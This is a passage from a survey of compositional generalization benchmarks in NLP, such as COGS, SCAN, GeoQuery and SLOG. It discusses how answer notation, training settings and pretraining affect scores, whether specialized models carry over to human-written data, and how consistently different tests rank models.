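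This also makes published COGS scores hard to compare. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) notes that researchers evaluated several systems only after converting the data to a variable-free format. Its own results include a second set of scores that ignore term order.

Human-written data has a similar problem, because its questions also come with answers in a formal notation. Yao and Koller scored T5 on GeoQuery by exact match and by whether the query returned the right answer from the database. T5's score was 73.9% by exact match and 79.9% by answer on the template split, and 35.8% and 50.5% on the length split. Some of the difference may come from wrong queries that return the right answer by luck, but a question can also have several correct queries, and exact match accepts only one.

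### Reformatting to raise scores

If notation matters this much, researchers could keep changing it until their scores go up. A reviewer of *ReCOGS* worried about this and called it "LF hacking" (LF stands for logical form). Wu and colleagues concede the risk but answer that a new format with exactly the same truth conditions leaves the generalization problem intact. In their view, researchers would learn from consistent gains which representations suit their models, while failures that persist in every format would point to deep limitations.

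That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, and the variable-free notation did not meet it. Wu and colleagues tried a variant in which the logical form marks "painting" with the same symbol as "on" and "in", and the transformer's accuracy on modified subjects rose sharply to 82.7%. As Moisio and colleagues point out, this amounts to adding a new preposition and showing it in subjects during training, so the network no longer has to handle a new structure. Wu and colleagues had labeled the variant "easy" and left it out of ReCOGS.

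Changing the notation of the answers can make the task easier for a model even when the meaning is preserved, for example by putting the parts of the answer in the same order as the sentence. It is probably safest to choose several equivalent notations before testing and report the scores for all of them.

### Training for longer

A score can also change when the data stays the same. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) raised a transformer's COGS accuracy from 35% to 81% by changing only how they configured and trained it.

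Most of the gain came from turning off early stopping, a standard precaution that ends training once a model stops improving on held-back examples. In COGS, the held-back examples resemble the training data, so any reasonable network soon gets nearly all of them right, but its accuracy on new combinations can keep rising long afterward. With Kim and Linzen's own code, removing early stopping alone raised the score from 35% to 65%. Most of the remaining gain came from using a fixed learning rate, scaling the numbers that represent words and positions differently, and removing label smoothing, a technique that keeps a network from becoming too confident.

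Ordinary test sentences did not reveal the effect of the scaling method. The networks scored 100% on them with all three methods, but 62%, 78% and 80% on the generalization set. Chance also affected the results. When Csordás and colleagues changed the random seed in the original code from 1 to 2, accuracy fell to 2.5%.

Better training improved only the lexical cases, which test known words in new roles. Wu and colleagues list this transformer at 95% on those cases and 0% on all three structural ones, which test new structures. Since 18 of the 21 cases are lexical, 95% on those alone gives about 81% overall.

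Results differed on other artificial tests. On PCFG SET, a string-editing task designed by Hupkes and colleagues, longer training raised the transformer's systematicity score from 72% to 87% and its productivity score from 50% to 65%. Two changes to the architecture, using the same weights in every layer and relative position encoding, raised these scores to 96% and 85%. A transformer takes in all the words at once, so it needs extra information about their order. The usual method labels each word with its place in the sequence, so positions beyond the training length are new to the network. Relative encoding uses the distance between words instead.

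On COGS, relative encoding added only about one point, but it made a large difference on SCAN's length split. Networks with the usual encoding tend to learn the positions where a sequence may end. When Csordás and colleagues allowed training examples of up to 26 actions, relative encoding raised the accuracy of a transformer with shared layers from 21% to 100%. With the original limit of 22 actions, accuracy with relative encoding was only 20%. About 80% of the test commands in the original split contain combinations that are missing from training, and better position encoding can't provide them.

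Changes to training made almost no difference on CFQ's maximum compound divergence splits, where the average score was 20%, compared with 19% before. Poor training therefore explains much of some famous failures but almost none of others.

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they had to check the generalization set to find out what worked, because scores on the ordinary examples didn't distinguish good networks from bad ones. Checking it repeatedly risks fitting a model to the test, so they recommend that future datasets include a separate set of new combinations for use during development.

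### More verbs in SCAN

SCAN's "jump" split gives a network only three other ordinary verbs from which to learn how verbs behave. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, added more verbs that follow the same rules, such as "swim" and "clap". They kept the test the same, did not enlarge the training set, and still presented "jump" only by itself in training. With enough verbs, both LSTMs and transformers scored almost perfectly. A transformer could do well with as few as 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number. Moisio and colleagues' experiments with 90 invented verbs build on this result.

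The extra verbs helped only if the network saw them in use, and networks struggled when most of the verbs appeared in just one or very few longer commands. Patel and colleagues also found that, as the number of verbs grew, the network's internal representation of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs, which would make the network more likely to treat them all alike.

In another experiment, they changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK and left everything else alone. The input word was just as isolated as before, but a transformer now scored almost perfectly. This supports Lake and Baroni's explanation that the "turn left" split is easier because its actions were already familiar. Much of the difficulty with "jump" seems to be that the network has to output JUMP in places where it has never done so.

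They also trained a transformer on 50 verbs and then continued its training on the original SCAN data. It did very badly on "jump" when all its weights could change, but was nearly perfect when only its word representations and output layer could change. The network had already learned a rule that worked for new verbs, and ordinary training on SCAN spoiled it.

Patel and colleagues conclude that earlier work underestimated standard networks. They also found that reducing the number of example words in COGS lowered the scores, so its varied vocabulary may be one reason why networks find its lexical cases easier than SCAN's "jump". Still, the people who learned invented words for colored circles did well after seeing only three other color words in use, so a defender of SCAN can fairly say that needing dozens of verbs is itself a weakness. Patel and colleagues accept that standard networks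 have a weaker tendency to generalize this way than specialized ones.

### Words that a model already knows

Pretrained models raise the opposite concern, that their scores are too high. COGS limits "hedgehog" to a single training sentence, but a model pretrained on much of the web has almost certainly seen the word as both subject and object many times. A 2022 paper by the creators of COGS and a third researcher compares this to running the well-known "wug" test, in which children give the plural of an invented word, with a real word like "slug". A child could then answer by remembering having heard "slugs".

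To measure the effect, they replaced the restricted words and retrained T5. One version used invented strings such as "bahufowu", which they had checked were absent from T5's pretraining text. T5 breaks such strings into pieces it already knows. The other version used new entries in the model's vocabulary, whose representations started out as random numbers. They also tested the same words in new sentences but in their familiar roles, to see how much of any drop came from the words being unfamiliar.

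| Restricted words | Whole generalization set | Lexical cases only | Same words in familiar roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New vocabulary entries | 32% | 37% | 79% |

The overall score fell by 14 to 19 points with invented strings and by about 51 points with new entries. When the researchers set the starting values for the new entries in two other ways, the scores were only 6%. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalize.

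The last two columns suggest that the two drops have different causes. With invented strings, T5 did no worse in new roles than in familiar ones, so it mostly had trouble with the strange word rather than the new combination. With new entries, it got 79% right in familiar roles and 37% in new ones, so there the new combination was the problem. About 97% of its answers to the lexical cases contained a new word, so it could write such words.

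Even so, the 32% is not a clean measure of T5's ability to compose. A smaller T5 scored 75% on the version with new entries when it had no pretraining and 28% after full pretraining. The drop probably occurred because a new entry fits badly into a network whose other representations have already settled, since pretraining on a trillion words is unlikely to have destroyed a general ability to combine words. The researchers point out that this would not affect a system that truly worked by rules, but the invented strings are more informative about how a model handles new words in ordinary text.

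In an extension of the experiment, *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) found that replacing the words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of other models. A similar problem has turned up with images. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues examined models based on CLIP, which matches pictures with text. On artificial data, the models' accuracy fell steadily as the share of combinations they had not seen in training increased.

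### Later revisions of COGS

ReCOGS changes the notation of COGS but adds no structural kinds of generalization. SLOG, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds 17, with 1,000 test sentences each. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) calls SLOG the current standard for structural generalization. Six of the new kinds involve deeper nesting, six involve questions with words like "what" and "who", and four move modifiers from objects to subjects. The remaining one concerns the role a noun plays in the relative clause that modifies it, such as "that the cat saw".

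A high average on SLOG can no longer come from lexical cases alone. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) reports a score of 70.8% for AM-Parser, which uses a neural network to assign a type to each word and then combines the words with hand-written rules. Both papers say SLOG and COGS have the same training set, but they count 32,755 examples, 8,600 more than Kim and Linzen report. Scores on the two datasets may therefore differ for reasons other than the new test sentences.

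Results on SLOG still depend on notation. Moisio and colleagues made variants of SLOG in 2026 and found that surface properties of the logical form, such as the order of its terms, affected the results.

### Doubts about low scores

The shortcut criticism, such as the argument about a pointer program for SCAN, mainly concerns high scores. The experiments with notation, vocabulary and training give just as much reason to doubt low scores. A transformer scored 35% on COGS largely because its training was stopped too early, and T5's score of 83% was partly due to words it had already seen in pretraining.

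The two criticisms also call for different checks. A test for a shortcut has to be built around that particular shortcut. Researchers can expose an effect of format or training by rerunning the same test with other labels, other words or another random seed. A failure that persists through all of these changes is much better evidence of a weakness. Scores on CFQ's hardest splits stayed low after better training, and scores on modified subjects stayed low in the new notation of ReCOGS. But Moisio and colleagues largely fixed the failure on modified subjects by adding more kinds of noun phrase to the training data, so even a persistent failure may be due to the data as much as to the network.

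## Do models built for artificial tests do better on human-written language?

If artificial tests measure an ability that people use in ordinary language, a model designed to pass them should also do better on sentences that people wrote. For several years, few researchers checked whether this was true. Shaw and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that most researchers tested new combinations only on artificial data and used human-written data only with ordinary splits, so a model that did well on one kind of test was seldom tried on the other.

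### SCAN specialists on human-written questions

Shaw and colleagues looked for models that had done well on SCAN and could also run on GeoQuery, a set of human-written questions about US geography. This ruled out several models. Some needed a researcher to tell them which action each basic word stands for. Another needed a grammar similar to the one that generated the training data, and nobody has such a grammar for real questions.

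They chose two recurrent networks from 2019 that needed no such help, Syntactic Attention and CGPS. Syntactic Attention separates word order from word meaning. One part uses word order to select which word to attend to next, and another produces the output from that word alone. Once the network has learned that "jump" means JUMP, it can output JUMP wherever it attends to "jump". CGPS, which was designed for swapping basic words and beat people on part of the invented-word task, relies on a similar separation.

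The table compares both with T5-Base, a general-purpose pretrained model. The last column, from *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, shows an ordinary transformer with no pretraining. MCD and TMCD are the splits that maximize compound divergence.

| Split | Syntactic Attention | CGPS | T5-Base | Transformer, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 91.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 99.9% | 99.7% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
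| SCAN, length | 15.2% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| SCAN, MCD | 2.9% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.0% |
| GeoQuery, standard | 77.5% | 62.1% | 92.9% | 82.3% |
| GeoQuery, template | 70.6% | 32.8% | 87.0% | 56.7% |
| GeoQuery, length | 23.6% | 9.3% | 39.1% | 22.0% |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 0.0% | 32.3% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

Both models built for artificial tests scored lower than T5-Base on every GeoQuery split. One of them, CGPS, beat T5-Base on SCAN's length split but got less than a quarter of T5-Base's score on GeoQuery's length split. Even on SCAN, the two models had a large lead only on the "turn left" split, and they did worse than T5-Base on the MCD splits.

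This comparison is unfair, however, because T5-Base was pretrained on a huge amount of English text, while the specialized models were trained on only a few hundred GeoQuery questions. Pretraining probably helps a model recognize that "towns" and "cities" mean the same thing, regardless of how well it composes.

The ordinary transformer is a better comparison because it was also trained from scratch. CGPS still scores lower than the transformer on all four GeoQuery splits. Syntactic Attention scores about 14 points higher than the transformer on the template split, roughly the same on the length split and about 5 points lower on the standard split, and it fails completely on the TMCD split. The two studies used the same GeoQuery splits but trained their models separately, and *The Validity of Evaluation Results* also ignored differences in spacing when scoring. These differences in set-up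 probably don't explain the larger gaps, because T5's scores in the two studies differ by at most 4 points.

Since both specialists are recurrent networks, an ordinary recurrent network may be an even fairer comparison. A bidirectional LSTM (one that reads the sentence in both directions) scored 78.9% on the standard split and 55.9%, 16.2% and 37.1% on the compositional splits (template, length and TMCD). Syntactic Attention scored higher than the LSTM on template and length, so it is too strong to say that SCAN specialists are useless on human-written questions. But it scored zero on TMCD, which no one could have predicted from its SCAN results.

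*The Validity of Evaluation Results* also tested Neural-BTG, a specialized model that combines a grammar-based parser with a neural network, in the same set-up as the ordinary transformer. Neural-BTG scored slightly below the transformer on every GeoQuery and Spider split. This is weak evidence about transfer because Neural-BTG also did badly on the artificial data, scoring only 12.3% on SCAN's random split and 2.8% on the COGS generalization set.

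### A grammar learned from examples

Shaw and colleagues then built their own specialist, NQG, which learns a grammar from pairs of questions and queries. It works as follows:

1. It starts with one rule for each training example, which turns the whole question into the whole query. For GeoQuery and Spider, it also adds a rule for each word or phrase that is identical in a question and its query.
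2. It looks for more general rules that would make existing ones unnecessary. For example, it can split the rule that turns "largest state" into `largest(state)` into a rule for "largest X" and a rule for "state".
3. It adds the rule that shortens the overall description the most, deletes the rules that this makes redundant, and repeats the search until nothing helps.

The length of the description is

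$$L = l_N C_N + l_T C_T - \sum_{(x,y)} \log_2 \frac{|Z_{x,y}|}{|Z_{x,*}|}$$

C_T counts the words and symbols in the rules, C_N counts the blanks such as X, and l_T and l_N are their weights. For GeoQuery, a word has eight times the weight of a blank, which favors general rules. The sum runs over the training examples and penalizes ambiguity. Z_{x,*} contains every way of deriving an output from the question x, and Z_{x,y} contains the ways that lead to the correct query y. The penalty is zero if all derivations are correct and one bit if only half are.

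These are three of the rules it learned, written with X and Y for the blanks:

```
X after Y                      →  Y X
X thrice                       →  X X X
X have Y running through them  →  intersection(X, traverse_1(Y))
```

The first two are SCAN's own rules, which NQG recovered from the examples. The third is from GeoQuery and covers one of many ways to ask about rivers and states. NQG needed only 21 rules for 16,727 SCAN examples, but 234 rules for 600 GeoQuery examples. For Spider, it had more rules (4,155) than examples (3,282) because of the rules for identical words.

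When the grammar allows several derivations, a neural network picks the most likely one. That network is built on the pretrained model BERT, so NQG is a specialist that still partly relies on pretraining. But its rules come only from the training examples, and if no combination of rules fits a question, NQG gives no answer. In the table, coverage is the share of questions it answers and precision is the share of those answers that are right.

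| Data | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, all four compositional splits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GeoQuery, standard | 80.2% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GeoQuery, template | 64.5% | 95.8% | 61.9% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.3% | 86.4% | 37.4% |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 43.7% | 94.1% | 41.1% |
| Spider, random | 1.5% | 87.5% | 1.3% |
| Spider, TMCD | 0.6% | 85.7% | 0.5% |

NQG rarely gives a wrong answer on GeoQuery, even on the hardest splits, but it often gives no answer. On Spider's TMCD split, it answered about seven of 1,094 questions (0.6% coverage), so the precision figure there is almost meaningless.

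NQG scored 0.5% on Spider partly because people word their questions in varied ways, and NQG can use a word only if one of its rules contains it. The notation of the answers is another cause. GeoQuery's queries nest in roughly the same way as the phrases of the question, whereas a single phrase in a Spider question can affect several separate clauses of an SQL query. Most of the rules NQG learned for Spider just replace a name or value with a blank, as in "what is the id of the X named Y?" Shaw and colleagues suggest that an intermediate notation closer to English might help. Because the score partly reflects SQL, comparing it with NQG's score on SCAN doesn't show how much harder Spider's English is to compose.

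NQG also compares more favorably with the transformer without pretraining. It beats that model on all three of GeoQuery's compositional splits, by 15 points on the length split, but trails it by about 5 points on the standard split. Explicit rules seem to help with new combinations of human-written phrases but somewhat reduce accuracy on ordinary questions.

### Combining the grammar with T5

Because NQG is usually right when it answers, Shaw and colleagues built a hybrid, NQG-T5, that uses NQG's answer if there is one and T5's otherwise. It scores 100% on all of SCAN's compositional splits. On GeoQuery, it raises T5-Base's accuracy from 39.1% to 52.2% on the length split, from 87.0% to 88.8% on template and from 54.3% to 56.6% on TMCD, while accuracy on the standard split stays at 92.9%. The TMCD split has 440 test questions, so the gain there is about ten questions. On Spider, the hybrid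 almost always uses T5's answer and scores the same as T5 or up to 0.2 points lower.

The grammar that completely solved SCAN made a large difference on only one of GeoQuery's splits. Length is a known weakness of T5, whereas a grammar can apply its rules as often as a question requires.

T5's errors show that the weakness SCAN was meant to expose also occurs with human-written questions. For "how many states are next to major rivers", the correct query contains `intersection(major, river)`. In the training queries, another `intersection` follows "major" 28 times, and "river" never does. T5 wrote another `intersection` and added a placeholder for a place that the question doesn't mention. In 52 of T5-Base's 201 errors on the TMCD split, the first mistake came where the correct symbol would have completed a three-symbol sequence absent from the training queries. This is similar to the failure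 on SCAN's "jump" split, where networks had trouble writing JUMP after other actions. However, the models that solved this problem on SCAN mostly didn't solve it on GeoQuery.

### Recombined training examples

A year later, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021), a group that included several of the same researchers, found a better way to use a grammar. In *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, they built the Compositional Structure Learner (CSL), which learns a grammar much as NQG does. CSL also learns how likely each rule is to appear inside another, so it can generate new pairs of questions and queries. They usually generated 100,000 pairs and trained T5 on a roughly equal mixture of these and the original data.

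Besides GeoQuery, they used SMCalFlow-CS, a set of human-written requests to a digital assistant. Some requests are about calendar events and others are about who works for whom in a company. The compositional test contains requests that combine the two, such as "create an event with my manager", and the training data has only 8, 16 or 32 of these.

| Test | T5 | T5 with CSL's examples |
|---|---|---|
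| SCAN, length | 14.4% | 99.2% |
| SCAN, MCD | 15.4% | 99.4% |
| COGS, generalization set | 89.8% | 99.5% |
| GeoQuery, standard | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| GeoQuery, template | 84.8% | 89.3% |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 69.2% | 74.9% |
| GeoQuery, length | 41.8% | 67.8% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, mixed requests (8 in training) | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, mixed requests (32 in training) | 59.0% | 70.4% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, ordinary requests (32 mixed in training) | 85.2% | 84.0% |

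(The COGS scores are for a variable-free notation, and the GeoQuery template and TMCD figures are averages over three new splits, so they are not comparable with Shaw and colleagues' figures.)

This is the clearest case of a method that works on both kinds of data. The gains on human-written data are much smaller than on SCAN, but they appear on every compositional split. T5 did slightly worse on ordinary requests, possibly because many of the remaining errors there involve ambiguous requests.

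On its own, CSL would have looked like another specialized model that failed. With 8 mixed requests in training, its grammar covered only 6.6% of the mixed test requests, and it got 5.3% of them right. Using CSL's answers where available and T5's elsewhere, as in NQG-T5, raised T5's score by less than 2 points, but training T5 on CSL's examples raised it by about 17 points.

T5 also improved on requests the grammar could not handle, from 33.4% to 50.1%. On GeoQuery's length split, its accuracy on questions outside the grammar rose from 35.4% to 61.3%. T5 evidently learned something about combining parts from the generated examples that it could apply to wording the grammar didn't cover.

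How the examples are generated also affects the results. GECA, an earlier method of recombining training examples, lowered T5's scores on GeoQuery's template and TMCD splits by 2 to 3 points but raised its score on the length split. Qiu and colleagues explain that GECA can produce incorrect examples.

### A transformer adapted to SCAN

Chaabouni and colleagues asked the same question about translation. They added features to a transformer that were similar to those of the convolutional network that had done well on SCAN's "jump" split in Dessì and Baroni's experiments. That network processes nearby words first and has gates, which control how much new information each layer lets through.

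Their gate multiplies the output of each layer's self-attention (the attention among the words of one sequence) by a learned number between 0 and 1. They combined the gate with three ways of making attention more local. One version replaced self-attention with convolutions, and another blocked attention beyond a fixed distance. In the most flexible version, the network learned how much to favor each distance. The score for how strongly word i attends to word j became

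$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{i-j}$$

The first term is the usual comparison of the two words' vectors, which have length d. The second is a learned bias that depends only on the distance and direction between the words. All distances beyond a chosen limit share one value, so the network can still attend to distant words.

They first tested the variants on "jump" and then on a standard German–English translation dataset. Only the version with learned position biases translated as well as the ordinary transformer, so they chose it for their main experiments on two harder kinds of translation.

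The first kind was translation with little training data, between English and Nepali and between English and Sinhala. The second was a test that Chaabouni and colleagues modeled on "jump" and based on French word order. Some French adjectives go before the noun and others after it, so "new response" is "nouvelle réponse" but "specific response" is "réponse spécifique". The researchers took real sentences from the European Parliament, chose eight nouns, and filtered the roughly 1.5 million training pairs so that each of the eight appeared with only one adjective. For example, "response" appeared only with "specific", though "specific" and "new" both appeared with many other nouns. The 659 test sentences paired the eight nouns with adjectives that require the opposite order from the one seen in training, as in "new response".

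A translation counted as correct if it contained both the expected noun and the expected adjective. There was no need to check their order, because it was right whenever both words appeared. Models that failed usually produced translations that didn't require the new order. In one sentence, the ordinary transformer translated "good solution" as "solution adéquate" instead of "bonne solution", using a near-synonym that goes after the noun, as "permanent" had in training. In others, it left out the adjective. A good synonym in the right order also counted as wrong, so the scores somewhat understate how well the models did.

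| Model | SCAN, "jump" | German–English, BLEU | English–Nepali, BLEU | Noun–adjective test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.4% | 34.64 | 4.43 | 64% |
| Gate only | 17.2% | 34.28 | 4.36 | 70% |
| Gate and convolutions | 25.7% | 33.44 | 4.63 | 67% |
| Gate and fixed distance | 33.6% | 34.32 | 4.12 | 68% |
| Gate and position biases | 43.0% | 34.66 | 5.01 | 73% |

All four changes raised the "jump" score, but three of them lowered the German–English score. The version with convolutions also fell from 97.6% to 38.4% on SCAN's "around right" split, so a change that helps on one artificial split can hurt on another. The chosen model was also the best on "jump", so choosing by "jump" alone would have led to the same model. But a researcher who had tried only the gate, or only the gate with a fixed distance, would have improved the "jump" score and made German–English translation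 worse.

On the noun–adjective test, the chosen model scored 9 percentage points higher than the ordinary transformer (14% in relative terms), a difference of about 60 sentences. The other variants also scored higher, but not significantly. This is some evidence that what helps with "jump" also helps with a very similar problem in real sentences. However, the test covers only eight nouns, and its designers built it to resemble the SCAN split they had used to develop the model.

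With little training data, the modified model's relative gains range from 3.6% to 13.1%, but the largest is only 0.58 BLEU, from 4.43 to 5.01, and both scores indicate very poor translations. Chaabouni and colleagues also tried 27 times as many combinations of settings for the modified model as for the ordinary transformer, because the modified model had three extra settings with three values each. This may account for part of the gain.

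It is also unclear what transferred. The position biases are a slight variation on those in T5, a model developed for natural language, so they may be good for language in general and happen to help on SCAN too. Chaabouni and colleagues report translation scores only for versions that include the gate, so their results don't isolate the effect of the biases.

### Strict and flexible versions of one design

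The conflict between SCAN and real text is sharper in a later experiment. *Inducing Systematicity in Transformers by Attending to Structurally Quantized Embeddings* (Jiang, Zhou and Bansal, 2024) introduces a transformer that sorts words into a few classes by how they behave in sentences, so that "jump" ends up with "walk" and "run". In the strict version, the encoder's attention depends only on the classes, so it treats "jump twice" exactly like "walk twice". In the flexible version, attention depends on the words themselves, but training pushes the results toward those the classes would give.

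They tested both on a version of the "jump" split with twice as many verbs and on CoGnition, an English–Chinese translation dataset. CoGnition's training sentences come from short stories written by people, while its test sentences are artificial combinations of familiar phrases.

| Version | SCAN, "jump" with more verbs | CoGnition, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Word classes with strict attention | 99.4% | 59.9 |
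| Word classes with flexible attention | 47.4% | 62.4 |
| Word classes with ordinary attention | 53.8% | 61.1 |

The versions' ranking on SCAN is completely reversed on translation. The version that does best on SCAN is the worst at translation, and the version that translates best does slightly worse on SCAN than one with ordinary attention, though the SCAN scores for those last two vary a great deal between runs.

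Jiang and colleagues explain this with a well-known pair of sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The two adjectives behave alike grammatically and would probably fall into the same class, so strict attention would be identical in both sentences and could not help identify the right noun. SCAN never requires this kind of knowledge, so ignoring it doesn't hurt a network's performance there.

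The flexible version also improved translation between English and German and between English and French, by 0.7 to 1.4 BLEU. These experiments used ordinary test sets with no compositional split, and much more training data than the Nepali and Sinhala experiments. A bias toward treating similar words alike can therefore help with real text in general, provided the network can override it.

### Real sentences with many new combinations

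Jiang and colleagues tested translation on either artificial sentences or an ordinary split of the data. Zheng and Lapata (2022), in *Real-World Compositional Generalization with Disentangled Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, instead searched real text for sentences that combine familiar pieces in new ways. They worried that artificial data "may lead to simplistic modeling solutions", and wanted to know whether their own model, Dangle, which had done well on artificial tests, was such a solution. An ordinary transformer encodes the source sentence once, but Dangle encodes it again for each output word, taking into account the words it has already produced.

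Zheng and Lapata trained on one German–English dataset and took their test sentences from another:

1. They removed sentences with words that were rare or absent in the training data, which left about 1.3 million.
2. For each remaining sentence, they found the smallest number of familiar word sequences that could make it up and divided this by the sentence's length. "You have disabled your javascript!" needs five pieces for six words and punctuation marks, giving 0.83. They kept the 60,000 sentences with the highest values.
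3. They had ten transformers translate these and measured how much the ten disagreed. They discarded the 2,000 most uncertain sentences, which were mostly garbled, and sampled 3,000 from the next 18,000.

On this test, the ordinary transformer scored 11.4 BLEU, Dangle 11.8 and an improved version, R-Dangle, 12.3. All three scored about 36 on ordinary test sentences. R-Dangle's advantage over the transformer grew as sentences needed more pieces, as one would expect if the design specifically helps with new combinations. R-Dangle also raised the score of BART, a pretrained model, by 2 to 4 points on the mixed requests in SMCalFlow-CS.

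The gains are real but small. An ordinary transformer with more layers scored 1.9 BLEU higher than the earlier one on the same test, about twice the gain from R-Dangle. Choosing sentences on which ordinary transformers disagree may also slightly favor a model that works differently.

### Newer specialized models

Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, avoided the problem of pretraining by training every model from scratch. Their network stores phrases as trees and has three basic operations: taking the left branch of a tree, taking the right branch, and joining two trees. On average across several datasets, it did well on a wider range of new conditions than the comparison models. But a transformer still chooses which operation to apply, and Soulos and colleagues acknowledge that the network has trouble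 generalizing on some tasks.

Specialized models also continue to improve on artificial data. The system in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* learns its own rules for combining neighboring parts of a sentence. It scores 100% on 11 of SLOG's 17 structural categories, including three that AM-Parser, which relies on hand-written rules, cannot handle. But SCAN scores predicted GeoQuery scores poorly, so this result alone gives little reason to expect an improvement on human-written questions.

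Some recent work with human-written data tests prompting methods rather than new architectures. *Diverse In-Context Example Selection After Decomposing Programs and Aligned Utterances* (2025), for example, uses GeoQuery and SMCalFlow-CS to compare ways of choosing the examples in a large language model's prompt.

### When improvements carry over

A model that does better on an artificial test does not always do better on human-written language. CGPS and the strict version of Jiang and colleagues' transformer are counterexamples. But there is good evidence that a bias toward composition can help with human-written language if the model remains free to depart from it. T5 could learn from CSL's examples without being limited to CSL's grammar, and the learned position biases let a transformer attend to distant words when necessary. The benefit is usually largest when the test contains new combinations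 or training data is scarce, and it is far smaller than on SCAN.

Adapting a parser built for real text to artificial tests may be safer than the reverse. According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022), AM-Parser was the first semantic parser to reach high accuracy on all the major collections of sentences annotated with graphs of their meaning. Its designers had dealt with the variety of real sentences before researchers adapted it to COGS. It later did far better on SLOG than networks without built-in rules, so a strongly compositional design can work on both kinds of data.

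## Do artificial and human-written tests rank models alike?

Shaw and colleagues showed that particular models specialized for SCAN do badly on human-written questions, but results from a few models aren't enough to establish whether artificial tests are generally poor predictors of performance on human-written ones. Answering that requires comparing how two tests rank a whole set of models.

Rankings matter because researchers mostly use test scores to choose between designs. A score of 60% on SCAN means little in itself, since commands such as "turn left and jump twice" have no practical use. But if the model with the higher SCAN score were usually also better on real text, SCAN would still be an easy and useful way to compare models. A test made of realistic sentences could also mislead researchers if it ranked models in the wrong order.

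### Measuring agreement

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, introduced a measure of this agreement called concurrence. It is the correlation between two tests' scores over the same set of models, with each model trained separately for each test. One of the correlations they used is Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), which ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. For each pair of models, one checks whether both tests put the same model ahead. If C pairs are in the same order on both tests, D pairs are in opposite orders and N is the number of all pairs, then

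$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. As a rough guideline, Liu and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as high.

The table shows an example with mean scores from *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, which applied the measure to tests of compositional generalization.

| Model | COGS, generalization set | Rank | GeoQuery, TMCD split | Rank |
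|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9% | 1 | 54.1% | 1 |
| BART | 78.6% | 2 | 48.2% | 2 |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 56.1% | 3 | 37.9% | 3 |
| One-directional LSTM | 21.3% | 4 | 35.8% | 6 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 14.8% | 5 | 37.1% | 4 |
| Neural-BTG | 2.8% | 6 | 36.9% | 5 |

Six models make 15 pairs, and COGS and GeoQuery order two of those pairs differently. The one-directional LSTM beats the bidirectional LSTM and Neural-BTG on COGS but loses to both on GeoQuery. So τ is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. This value is only an illustration based on mean scores. The published τ for these two tests also reflects variation between training runs and is below 0.7. The last three models are within 1.3 points of one another on GeoQuery, so their order there could easily change with another run.

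### Agreement across four datasets

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* ranked these six models on 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. The average concurrence across the 153 pairs of splits was only 0.22. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, a split's concurrence with itself averaged 0.76, so they lowered the threshold for high agreement to 0.7. Only 10 of the pairs reached it.

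| Pairs of splits | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Both human-written | 0.54 |
| Both artificial | 0.22 |
| One artificial, one human-written | 0.19 |
| Same dataset, different kinds of split | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same kind of split | 0.32 |
| Length splits of different datasets | 0.16 |

Taken at face value, the third row means that an artificial test is a poor guide to how models will rank on a human-written one. (The first three averages, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind, come to 0.26 instead of 0.22. The first two probably include each split's agreement with itself, which would make them somewhat too high.)

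Splits from different datasets agreed no better when they were of the same kind, so the disagreement may not be explained by splits testing different abilities, such as handling longer inputs or new pairs of words. The length splits show this most clearly because all four datasets had one, including one the researchers made for COGS. COGS and GeoQuery agreed best, at 0.54, even though one is artificial and the other human-written. The two human-written datasets reached only 0.23, and all three pairs that included SCAN were close to zero.

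### Weighing the averages

Six models give only coarse rankings. Two random orders of six models agree on at least 13 of the 15 pairs about 2.8% of the time, so chance would produce about four such matches among 153 comparisons. Some of the ten high values also have little evidence behind them. For example, SCAN's template split and Spider's random split have a concurrence of 0.76, and their mean scores put all six models in the same order, but five of the six scored between 0.0% and 1.1% on that SCAN split.

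Pretraining accounts for much of the agreement among human-written tests. T5 and BART are the only pretrained models in the study, and they take the top two places on six of the eight human-written splits. If two tests both ranked T5 and BART above the other four models but were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on the order of eight of the 15 pairs of models. The other seven pairs would cancel out on average, giving a τ of about 0.53, which is almost exactly the average for pairs of human-written tests.

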